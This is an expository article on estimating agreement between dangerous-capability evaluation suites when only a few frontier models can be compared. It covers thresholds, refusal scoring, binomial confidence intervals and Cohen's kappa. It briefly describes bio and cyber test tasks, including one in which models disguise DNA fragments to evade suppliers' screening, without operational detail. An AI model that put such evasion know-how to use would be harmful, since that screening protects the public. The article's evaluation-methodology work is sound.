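# Estimating agreement between dangerous capability suites from very few frontier models

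## Capability suites, threshold verdicts and why so few models can be compared

A capability suite is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that measures one dangerous capability, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon or to carry out a cyberattack. AI developers, government institutes and private testing firms run these suites on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, usually before release. A suite can guide decisions once it has a threshold, the score at or above which a model counts as having the dangerous capability. The verdict is "above" if the model's score reaches the threshold and "below" if it doesn't. Several suites now exist for each of the main dangers, and two suites for the same danger can give different verdicts on the same model. The direct way to check how often they agree is to run both on many models and count the matching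 verdicts, but there are few frontier models to run them on.

These verdicts matter for both company policy and regulation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. Nine of the policies include capability thresholds that call for new safeguards. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds. Neither provision, as METR quotes it, names a capability suite.

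In most of these policies, though, a "threshold" is a description in words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, defines "High" cyber capability as removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, a definition that implies no particular score. The descriptions differ between companies and change over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The clearest usage is to call each description a "level" and keep "threshold" for a cut-off score on one suite.

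### From a score to a verdict

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a biology suite, tested eight frontier models on three tasks, each a step on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. In Fragment Design, the model designs short pieces of DNA that join into a longer target. In Screening Evasion, it disguises the pieces so that DNA suppliers' checks miss them. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code for a laboratory robot to join them. Each model attempted each task ten times, and a program scored each answer from 0 to 1 against fixed criteria, with partial credit. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, written on behalf of the group that built the suite, explains that a full score on Fragment Design means the pieces assemble correctly and meet the suppliers' size limits. Biologists with a doctorate or similar experience had up to five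 hours for each task and averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 respectively.

These results don't yet yield a verdict, because Liu and colleagues provide human scores for comparison but no danger threshold. If the threshold is the average human score, every model with a usable score exceeds it on all three tasks, and the narrowest margin is Claude Sonnet 4's 0.39 against 0.22 on Screening Evasion. If the threshold is instead the 90th percentile of the human experts, five models are above it on Fragment Design and three are below. The closest models on either side are Qwen3.5, which scored 0.76 (92nd percentile), and Kimi K2.5, which scored 0.75 (58th percentile), each with a standard error of 0.02. Only twelve experts did that task, so the percentiles come in coarse steps, and a gap of 0.01, which chance alone could easily produce, leads to opposite verdicts.

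The rule for scoring refusals matters as much as the cut-off. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every Screening Evasion sample, and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of them. Liu and colleagues excluded refused samples, which left four usable scores from eight models. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they do not hide ability. Under that rule, the three models that refused every sample would have received the top score. Two laboratories can therefore run the same tasks on the same model and report opposite verdicts unless the suite specifies how to score refusals.

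Other testers set thresholds differently. The policy of the developer Magic, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to a full system of dangerous capability evaluations once a model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public coding test. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from Irregular, a security firm that tests frontier models, proposes a more elaborate method. The tester sorts the tasks by difficulty, plots the model's success rate at each difficulty, and finds the difficulty at which the success rate falls below a level fixed in advance, for example 10%. Irregular concedes that this loses information but argues that decision-makers often need one number.

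### Verdicts and classifications

A verdict is only one input to a developer's classification, which is its final decision about whether a model has reached a level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes industry practice as running structured tests and then analysing the results with expert judgement and wider context.

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, shows that a model can pass every suite without definitive evidence that it has reached the capability level in question. OpenAI used three cyber suites: a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string; CVE-Bench, which consists of real vulnerabilities in web applications; and Cyber Range, a collection of attacks on simulated networks. Each had a threshold, though the text of the system card gives no cut-off values. Earlier models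 had missed at least one of the three. GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all, with 90% on CVE-Bench and 12 of 15 scenarios on Cyber Range. OpenAI regards three passes as necessary for its High level but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule the level out, which is known as a precautionary classification.

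Developers may also judge that a model has not reached a capability level despite its test results. A late-2025 table of developers' tests by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as having crossed an early-warning threshold for cyber. Google DeepMind still judged that the model had not reached the level itself. In some cases, the suites have little influence on the classification. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning it scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company based its determination primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

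The basis for a classification can also change. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the cyber level above High. By 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra meets it. Counting how often two companies' classifications coincide would measure tests, caution and company judgement together. A study of agreement between suites has to start from the verdicts.

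### What agreement would settle

Two suites also gave conflicting results for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's verdict on Cyber Range was "above", but when Irregular ran the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios under realistic constraints, it solved none of them. Any threshold above zero on that suite would give "below". Suites can also rank models differently. On the eleven Cyber Range scenarios that both models faced, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking solved seven. On Irregular's three other groups of challenges, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher in two, including by 100% to 86% on simulated network attacks, and tied in the third. Irregular ran the two models with different software around them, which may explain part of the reversal.

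Evaluators, regulators and developers have practical reasons to want to know how common this is. An outside evaluator without access to a company's private suite would like to use its own. A regulator who receives a "below" verdict from each of two companies' suites has to know whether the verdicts mean the same thing. When a developer replaces a saturated suite, the new verdicts continue the old series only if both suites would have sorted the earlier models the same way.

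Agreement between suites does not show that they are accurate. Two suites that both leave out defended networks, for example, could agree on every model and both mislead about attacks on such networks. But nobody has a set of models whose true dangerous capability is known, so often suites can only be checked against each other.

### Why so few models

Few models count as frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits the term to models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and only a handful of companies build them.

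Those companies mostly choose their own suites and run them on their own models. In the Future of Life Institute's table, Anthropic's cyber tests include private challenges developed with Irregular and network ranges built with Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI has its own challenge set and range. Google DeepMind combines an in-house set with two outside ones and a benchmark of key attack skills. Cybench, a public set of challenges, is the only named cyber suite listed for more than one developer (Anthropic and xAI). The table lists no cyber evaluations for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Some tests are also hard to repeat elsewhere because they need people. In its review of Anthropic's judgement on the chemical and biological capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the judgement depends on human-intensive evaluations.

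Suites also change between releases. OpenAI rebuilt its capture-the-flag set in July 2025 and added four scenarios to Cyber Range for GPT-5.3-Codex. It has results on the new scenarios for two earlier models but not for GPT-5.2 Thinking, whose published pass rate of 47% counts those four as unsolved. Strictly, adding tasks creates a new suite, so verdicts from the old suite do not apply to it.

An outside evaluator could run one suite on every developer's models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, comes closest to doing this. It often has only a short time with a model before release, according to a speaker from the institute in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Published comparisons still cover few models. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models, released over eighteen months, on two simulated networks.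 An exercise in July 2026 also involved seven, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives pass rates for four models on the expert-level tasks in the institute's advanced suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on FrontierCyber, a suite of attacks on real software and hardware.

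Even fewer models can be used to estimate agreement, because each model needs results on both suites. OpenAI's system card reports results on both Cyber Range and Irregular's three groups of challenges for three models, and a result on CyScenarioBench for one. The models in such a set are also not independent of each other. For example, four of the eight models in ABC-Bench come from Anthropic.

Adding older models does not help much in estimating agreement, because they fall below every demanding threshold. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025, so all earlier models get the same "below" verdict on that suite. Developers also often spare weaker models the full tests, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that a comparison with previously evaluated models can usually clear them. The newest models, in contrast, may exceed every threshold. Epoch AI, a research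 institute, found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated rapidly, with models clearly above human experts. Two suites could plausibly disagree about models between these extremes, but models pass through that range quickly. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, and later that year the average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

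UK AISI tested a few models in that stretch on two simulated networks. A model counts as "above" on a network if it finished the whole attack at least once. GPT-5.5 was above on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it finished in 2 of 10 attempts. It was below on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview was above on both by May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Earlier models were below on both.

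### Eight models and two suites

An invented example with the same general shape is easier to calculate with. Eight models have gone through two cyber suites, each with its own threshold. Models 1, 2 and 3 score above the threshold on both suites. Model 4 scores above on the first suite and below on the second. No model does the reverse, and models 5 to 8 fall below on both. A two-by-two table counts the models in each combination:

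| | Second suite: above | Second suite: below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First suite: above** | 3 (both above) | 1 (first only) | 4 |
| **First suite: below** | 0 (second only) | 4 (neither) | 4 |
| **Total** | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Statisticians usually label the four cells *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading across the rows, so here *a* = 3, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = 4. The suites agree on the models in *a* and *d* and disagree on those in *b* and *c*. The row and column totals show that the first suite places four of the eight models above the threshold and the second places three. The usual measures of agreement, from the share of matching verdicts to Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance, can be calculated from these four counts alone.

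The table doesn't show how far model 4 fell below the threshold on the second suite. A miss by one point and a miss by fifty both count as one model in *b*. The zero in *c* means that every model above the threshold on the second suite is also above it on the first. This would happen if both suites measured the same ability and the second had a stricter threshold, but that interpretation rests on one model. If model 5 had scored above the threshold on the second suite alone, the table would show one disagreement in each direction and no sign that either suite was stricter.

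## Percent agreement and what a few models can show about it

Percent agreement is the share of models that get the same verdict from both suites. In the two-by-two table, it is (*a* + *d*) / *n*, where *n* is the number of models. The running example gives (3 + 4) / 8, or 87.5%. Unlike Cohen's kappa, percent agreement is not corrected for agreement expected by chance. Whether it needs a margin of error depends on which models it is meant to describe.

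### All the models, or a sample of them

The two suites agreed on seven of these eight models, and as a description of those eight, that count has no margin of error. Williams and Bornmann (2014), in *Sampling Issues in Bibliometric Analysis*, compare this view, which they later reject, to an election, where a poll has sampling error but nobody needs to estimate who won once the votes are counted. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that there is no sampling uncertainty when a researcher observes every unit in the population. Frontier models are so few that an evaluator with enough access could come close to testing all of them.

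In practice, though, people mostly want to know whether two suites would agree on a model that nobody has tested yet, for instance when they replace one suite with the other. For that purpose the eight models are a sample even if no other frontier models exist. Deming and Stephan, quoted by Williams and Bornmann, wrote in 1941 that for such purposes "a census is only a sample". Williams and Bornmann add another reason, which they find perhaps more compelling, that the observed cases come from a process involving chance and could have turned out differently. Model 4 might have scored above the second threshold on another attempt, or if its developer had trained it from a different random starting point.

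The two views concern different errors. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), a paper on choosing which cases to measure, separates them with an identity that carries over to models. Let p̂ be the agreement rate among the tested models, p_N the rate among all the frontier models that exist, and p the rate in the wider population they are supposed to represent, future models included. Then:

p̂ − p = (p̂ − p_N) + (p_N − p)

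Suppose twelve frontier models exist and eight have been tested on both suites, which agree on seven of them. The suites must then agree on between seven and eleven of the twelve, so p_N is between 58% and 92%. Testing the other four models would reduce p̂ − p_N to zero but would not change p_N − p, because that gap concerns models nobody has built.

One objection is that p may not refer to anything. *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) raises it about a set of 65 publications by one medical researcher. To treat them as a sample, we would have to imagine the researcher's career being replayed many times, and nobody can say how the actual career was selected. The larger population is also defined circularly, as whatever the data would have come from if they were a random sample. The same objection applies to frontier models, because AI development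 has happened only once and the models were not chosen at random.

Researchers also don't usually choose at random among the models they have. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tests models on Polish history exams, uses eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Random selection is possible if the population is broad enough. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) drew 100 models at random from OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface, and 71 met its reliability criteria and finished the evaluation. But that population includes models with as few as 3 billion parameters, and if suites agree that a small model is not dangerous, that is little evidence that they will agree about the next frontier release.

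A wide interval is still good evidence that there are too few models. *Caveats* quotes the statistician David Freedman, who held that the standard error of a convenience sample is best viewed as a "de minimis error estimate", roughly the uncertainty there would be if the cases were a simple random sample. The real uncertainty is usually larger, particularly when several models come from one family and the calculation counts them as separate, so a narrow interval is only weak evidence that there are enough models.

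Another response is to base the interval on an explicit assumption instead of random selection. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, argues for a model-based approach of this general kind. Here the assumption would be that the suites have the same probability of agreeing on every model, including the next one, and that results for different models are independent. People can at least debate whether this assumption holds. It is plausible if the next model is much like the eight already tested, but doubtful if most of those were far from both thresholds and the next one is close to them.

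*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) suggests treating data as a sample if anyone will apply the method beyond the cases already in hand. This is nearly always true of capability suites, so an agreement figure should come with an interval and a stated assumption that the models are a sample.

### The exact interval

The probability that the suites agree on any one model is θ. Under the assumption above, the number of agreements among *n* models follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson interval, usually called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly, contains the values of θ that the result does not rule out. At its lower limit, the probability of getting at least the observed number of agreements is 2.5%, and at its upper limit, the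 probability of getting at most that number is 2.5%.

The lower limit is easiest to calculate when the suites agree on every model. The probability of *n* agreements in a row is θⁿ, and setting this to 0.025 gives θ = 0.025^(1/*n*). For eight models the limit is 63%, so two suites that would disagree on 37% of models in the long run have about a 2.5% chance of agreeing on all eight.

For 7 of 8, as in the running example, the lower limit has to take in both seven and eight agreements:

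8θ⁷(1 − θ) + θ⁸ = 0.025

The lower limit is θ = 0.473. For the upper limit, the probability of seven or fewer agreements is 1 − θ⁸, which equals 0.025 when θ = 0.997. The exact 95% interval for an observed agreement of 87.5% is therefore 47% to 99.7%. The data are compatible with suites that nearly always agree and with suites that disagree about half the time.

### Other intervals

Introductory textbooks mostly teach the Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*), which treats the observed rate as normally distributed. For agreement on 7 of 8 models, it runs from 65% to 110%. The upper limit is impossible and the lower limit is too high. For 8 of 8, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to 100% alone. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both failures on a benchmark of 20 questions, and the arithmetic is the same when the cases are models.

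The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation, but it computes the standard error from each candidate value θ instead of the observed rate p̂. It contains every θ for which |p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96√(θ(1 − θ)/*n*). The interval therefore doesn't collapse to zero width when the suites agree on every model, and its lower limit in that case is *n*/(*n* + 3.84). If they agree on 7 of 8 models, the interval is 53% to 98%.

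A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about θ before seeing the data. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After seven agreements and one disagreement, it becomes a Beta(8, 2) distribution, whose middle 95% runs from about 52% to 97%. Given the prior, θ has a 95% probability of lying in that range, whereas the 95% of a confidence interval is how often the method produces an interval containing θ over repeated samples. The Bayesian calculation also gives a probability of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80%, that the suites will agree on the next model.

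With so few models, the choice of prior strongly affects the interval. An evaluator might choose a prior that favours high agreement, because two suites for the same danger are unlikely to agree only 20% of the time. A prior equivalent to eight extra agreements raises the lower limit from 52% to 71%, but half of the evidence is then assumed rather than observed. Bowyer and colleagues warn that informative priors narrow the interval at the risk of bias, and they use the uniform prior.

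The Wald interval can contain the true agreement rate much less often than its nominal 95%. Suppose the true rate is 90%. The suites will then agree on all eight models in 43% of samples (0.9⁸), and in those samples the Wald interval is the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate. Across all possible results, the Wald interval contains the true rate only 56% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson and Bayesian intervals and 99.5% for the exact interval.

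Simulations show the same pattern in larger samples. Anglin found that the Wald interval's coverage at high rates was often below 90% with fewer than 50 cases, and sometimes 60% or less. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that the interval's average coverage was 85.1% for samples of 20. Even with 100 cases, Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage of 92.5%.

Statisticians disagree about which of the other intervals is best. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval covers θ at least 95% of the time, and usually more, so it is wider than necessary. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) explains that no interval can have exactly 95% coverage at every θ, because the number of agreements is always a whole number. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson,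 and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, prefers a shortcut that adds two successes and two failures to the data before applying the Wald formula; for 7 of 8 it gives 51% to 99%. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) favours Wilson in most practical cases but Clopper-Pearson when it is essential to be conservative. Being conservative seems essential when claiming that one danger test can stand in for another, so the exact interval is a sensible default.

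These are the 95% lower limits when the two suites agree on every model:

| Models, all in agreement | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| 6 | 54% | 61% | 59% |
| 8 | 63% | 68% | 66% |
| 10 | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| 15 | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| 20 | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| 36 | 90% | 90% | 91% |

The exact method requires 36 models with no disagreements to put the lower limit at 90% or above. Someone who cares only about the lower limit could put the whole 5% error on that side and would need 29. Both numbers are far larger than the handful of frontier models that have results on any two suites. Any disagreements raise the requirement. For a true rate of 90%, Anglin calculates that the shortcut method requires 40 cases for an interval of ten percentage points either way, and 145 for one of five points either way.

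### One changed verdict

With eight models, percent agreement changes by 12.5 points each time one model switches between agreement and disagreement. Agreement would be 100% if model 4 had scored just above the threshold on the second suite, or 75% if model 3 had instead narrowly missed that threshold.

| Agreements | Wald | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 100% to 100% | 63% to 100% | 68% to 100% | 66% to 99.7% |
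| 7 of 8 | 65% to 110% | 47% to 99.7% | 53% to 98% | 52% to 97% |
| 6 of 8 | 45% to 105% | 35% to 97% | 41% to 93% | 40% to 93% |

Changing one verdict raises the exact lower limit by 16 points or lowers it by 12, while the choice of method moves it by at most six once the Wald interval is excluded. Checking verdicts near a threshold therefore deserves more effort than arguing about the formula. On ABC-Bench, for example, two models that scored 0.01 apart fell on opposite sides of a possible cut-off, so a small change in score could change a verdict. The intervals account for this kind of noise within a suite only where it happens to show up as disagreements.

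### Positive and negative agreement

Percent agreement gives a shared "above" and a shared "below" the same weight. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, recommend reporting the two separately:

positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

negative agreement = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)

Each model in *a* contributes two "above" verdicts, one from each suite, so *a* counts double. In the running example, the suites together give seven "above" verdicts, and six have a match on the other suite, so positive agreement is 6/7, or 86%. Of the nine "below" verdicts, eight have a match, so negative agreement is 89%. Percent agreement is the average of the two, weighted by the number of verdicts of each kind: (7 × 6/7 + 9 × 8/9) / 16 = 14/16, which is 87.5% again.

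The weighting becomes a problem when one kind of verdict is rare. Suppose an evaluator adds to the eight models twelve older ones that all fall below both thresholds. Percent agreement rises from 87.5% to 95%, and its exact interval narrows from 47–99.7% to 75–99.9%. Negative agreement rises to 97%. Positive agreement stays at 86% because the older models add no "above" verdicts, so the narrower interval reflects no new evidence about how the suites classify a dangerous model.

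Medical tests can disagree much more than this. *Challenges Encountered When Evaluating an Antibody-Detecting Point-of-Care Test for Taeniosis* compares four tests for tapeworm infection in a Zambian community where few people tested positive. Negative agreement was rather high for every pair of tests. But no sample was positive on both stool tests, so their positive agreement was 0%, and even for two blood tests that use the same antigen it was only 7%. Two tests can therefore have a high overall agreement rate and still agree on almost none of the positive cases.

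Positive agreement is also harder to estimate precisely than the overall rate, because it depends on fewer models. Vanbelle and colleagues caution that the standard large-sample intervals are unreliable with two observers and fewer than 30 patients, or when agreement is above 90%. Both conditions are likely in a comparison of capability suites. For two suites, an exact interval can instead be derived from the Jaccard coefficient, *J* = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), the share of models placed above by both suites among those placed above by at least one. Here *J* is 3 of 4, and its exact interval, taking those four models as given, is 19% to 99%. The conversion given by Vanbelle and colleagues, positive agreement = 2*J* / (1 + *J*), turns those limits into 33% and 99.7%.

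The case for giving positive agreement more weight is that missing a capability may do more harm than a false alarm. If a suite returns "below" for a model that has the capability, the developer may release it without the safeguards its policy calls for. If a suite returns "above" for a model that lacks the capability, the result is delay, unnecessary safeguards and refused requests. OpenAI seems to have weighed the harms this way when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. A developer could reasonably reply that false alarms also matter, particularly if they are frequent enough for staff to start discounting them, and that negative agreement is the better guide to false alarms.

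Neither measure shows which suite is wrong about Model 4, which may be a danger that the second suite missed or a false alarm from the first. The table can show the effect of replacing one suite with the other. If the second suite replaces the first, three of the four "above" verdicts remain (75%, with an exact interval of 19% to 99%). If the first suite replaces the second, all three "above" verdicts remain, but the lower limit is only 29% because the estimate rests on three models.

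## Cohen's kappa and its dependence on the mix of verdicts

Two suites can agree on most models even if their verdicts are unrelated. Suppose each suite independently gives "below" to 80% of models. Both will give "below" to 64% of the models (0.8 × 0.8) and "above" to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68%. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes hosted by the University of York, makes the same calculation for a medical panel whose members rated cases as appropriate or inappropriate. Pairs of members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases, but without knowing how often each member chose "appropriate", a reader cannot tell whether they agreed more often than chance would predict. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, from the same site, describes two observers who agree on 68% of subjects but do no better than chance, and concludes that the percentage "tells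 us nothing at all".

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. It has since become the standard measure of agreement between two raters, and *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many extensions that followed. The raters are usually described as two people who sort the same subjects into categories. Here the raters are the suites and the subjects are the models.

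### Kappa for the eight models

Kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the chance agreement, p_e, which is the agreement expected if the suites gave verdicts independently, each at its own observed rate:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value it could take. Kappa is therefore 1 when the suites agree on every model, 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

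In the running example, the suites agree on seven of eight models, so p_o is 0.875. The first suite places 4/8 of the models above its threshold and the second places 3/8 above. If the verdicts were independent, the expected shares would be:

both above: 4/8 × 3/8 = 12/64 = 0.1875

both below: 4/8 × 5/8 = 20/64 = 0.3125

These add up to a chance agreement of 0.5, and

κ = (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

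Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement, as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The suites disagree on 12.5% of the models and would be expected to disagree on 50% by chance, so kappa is again 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75.

"Chance" agreement is the agreement expected if someone kept each suite's eight verdicts but shuffled the second set among the models at random. It does not mean that either suite guesses. After such a shuffle, the two suites would agree on half of the models on average.

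Because one suite places four models above and the other places three, they must disagree on at least one. They could not have agreed more than they did, so the maximum attainable kappa is also 0.75. Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, suggest considering this maximum alongside kappa. Here the two are equal, so the whole shortfall from 1 comes from the second suite placing fewer models above, and none from the suites ordering the models differently. As before, that conclusion depends on model 4 alone.

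### The same agreement with a different mix

Kappa can change a great deal while percent agreement stays the same. In each of these tables, the suites agree on seven of eight models and the one disagreement is a model that only the first suite places above:

| Both above | First only | Neither | Chance agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 86% |
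| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.875 | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, the first suite places two models above and the second places one. Chance agreement is (2/8 × 1/8) + (6/8 × 7/8), or 0.6875. Observed agreement is 0.875, which exceeds chance by 0.1875 out of a possible 0.3125, so kappa is 0.60. In the third row, the second suite places every model below. Chance agreement is 7/8, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

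This is called the prevalence effect, after the medical term for how common a condition is. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example with two rheumatologists judging whether joint disease had progressed. They agree on 38 of 46 cases in each of two tables, but kappa is 0.63 when they see progression in 37% of cases on average and between 0.45 and 0.47 when they see it in 80%.

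Kappa is 0 in the third row because one suite gave every model the same verdict. When that happens, chance agreement equals observed agreement, whatever the other suite does. Kappa would still be 0 if the first suite had placed seven models above and the suites had agreed on only one. The zero is therefore not evidence that the suites are unrelated.

If both suites place all eight models on the same side, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Despite the perfect observed agreement, the table doesn't show whether the suites would separate a dangerous model from a harmless one in the same way.

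This can easily happen with real suites. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model Beam with twelve others on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The thirteen models scored between 48.3% and 61%. The human reference is 31%, which is above the median score of expert biologists on questions in their own fields. If that reference is the threshold, all thirteen models are above it, and kappa would be undefined for any second suite that also placed them all above its threshold.

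Reflection also got this outcome on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers more general laboratory knowledge. The same thirteen models scored between 43.2% and 59.3%, against a human reference of 33%. The two-by-two table has all thirteen models in the first cell. The exact interval for percent agreement starts at 75%, which might look respectable, but kappa is undefined.

Neither reference is a danger threshold. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it saw no material change compared with similar open-weight models. Higher cut-offs would also have revealed disagreements. With cut-offs of 60% on the pathogen test and 55% on the molecular biology test, chosen only because they divide the models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max are above on both. Beam, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are above on the pathogen test only, and the other eight models are below on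 both. Agreement falls from 100% to 77%, and kappa is 0.45. The scores are the same in both calculations, so the perfect agreement resulted from where the thresholds lay.

More "below" verdicts can also raise kappa. The three tables above replace some models with others and keep the total at eight. Adding the twelve older models that raised percent agreement to 95% changes the counts to 3, 1, 0 and 16, and kappa rises from 0.75 to 0.83. As more such models are added, kappa approaches 0.86, the positive agreement. Kappa rises even though the extra models raise chance agreement, because they also make the single disagreement a smaller share of the total.

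*Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page from the University at Buffalo, advises researchers to balance positives and negatives when they can choose their cases. Evaluators of frontier models have little choice of models, unless they deliberately weaken some to change the mix of verdicts.

### The dispute over the paradoxes

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti published two papers titled "High agreement but low kappa". Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) summarise the two paradoxes in those papers. The first is the prevalence effect, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because most verdicts are of one kind. The second, often called the bias effect, is that kappa can be higher when the two raters use the categories at different rates than when they use them at the same rate.

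An example with eight models shows the bias effect. Suppose both suites place two models above and two below, and they disagree on the remaining four. If each suite places two of those four above, both have an overall rate of one half. Chance agreement and observed agreement are then both 0.5, so kappa is 0. If the disagreements all run in one direction, with the first suite placing all four above and the second placing none of them above, the rates are 6/8 and 2/8. Observed agreement is still 0.5, but chance agreement drops to 0.375 and kappa rises to 0.20.

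This result makes some sense, because moving one threshold may correct a consistent difference in strictness, whereas scattered disagreements suggest that the suites measure different things. But a developer who swaps one suite for the other without changing the thresholds will see four verdicts change in either case, even though one case has a higher kappa.

Critics regard both effects as defects. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters both classify 118 of 125 subjects as positive and disagree on the other seven. Most people would expect a high coefficient when raters agree on 94% of subjects, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, and Cohen's kappa is −0.02. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) calls both coefficients "very unstable and often difficult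 to interpret" because they depend on prevalence and on differences between the raters' rates.

Gwet supports the complaint with a model in which the quality of the raters is fixed. In a version of that model for capability suites, each suite gives the right verdict on 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, and the two suites make errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), however many models are dangerous. But kappa is 0.64 if half the models are dangerous, 0.39 if a tenth are, and 0.25 if a twentieth are. Two laboratories could therefore find the same percent agreement for the same pair of suites but publish very different kappas, only because they tested different models.

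Defenders of kappa reply that it measures reliability rather than agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues define agreement as how often two results match, and reliability as how well a measurement tells subjects apart within a particular population. Kappa is close to the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure of reliability that compares the variation between subjects with the total variation, including error. If the subjects hardly differ, the same amount of error makes up more of the total, and reliability falls. On this view, a low kappa in a one-sided sample is correct, because the verdicts are poor at separating the few cases that differ from the rest. Vanbelle and colleagues add that kappa is close to the intraclass correlation mainly when there are more than twenty subjects, so with eight models the intraclass correlation is only a rough guide to what kappa means.

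Gwet's own model gives kappa's defenders some support. When half the models are dangerous and one suite gives an "above" verdict, the other has an 82% chance of doing the same. When only 5% are dangerous, that chance falls to 36%, because most "above" verdicts are then false alarms and the suites seldom raise the same ones. Kappa also falls, while percent agreement stays at 82%, so kappa is more informative for a regulator who wants to know whether another suite would confirm an "above" verdict.

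The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful for capability suites, because errors are most likely for models close to a threshold. Percent agreement therefore also depends on which models are chosen.

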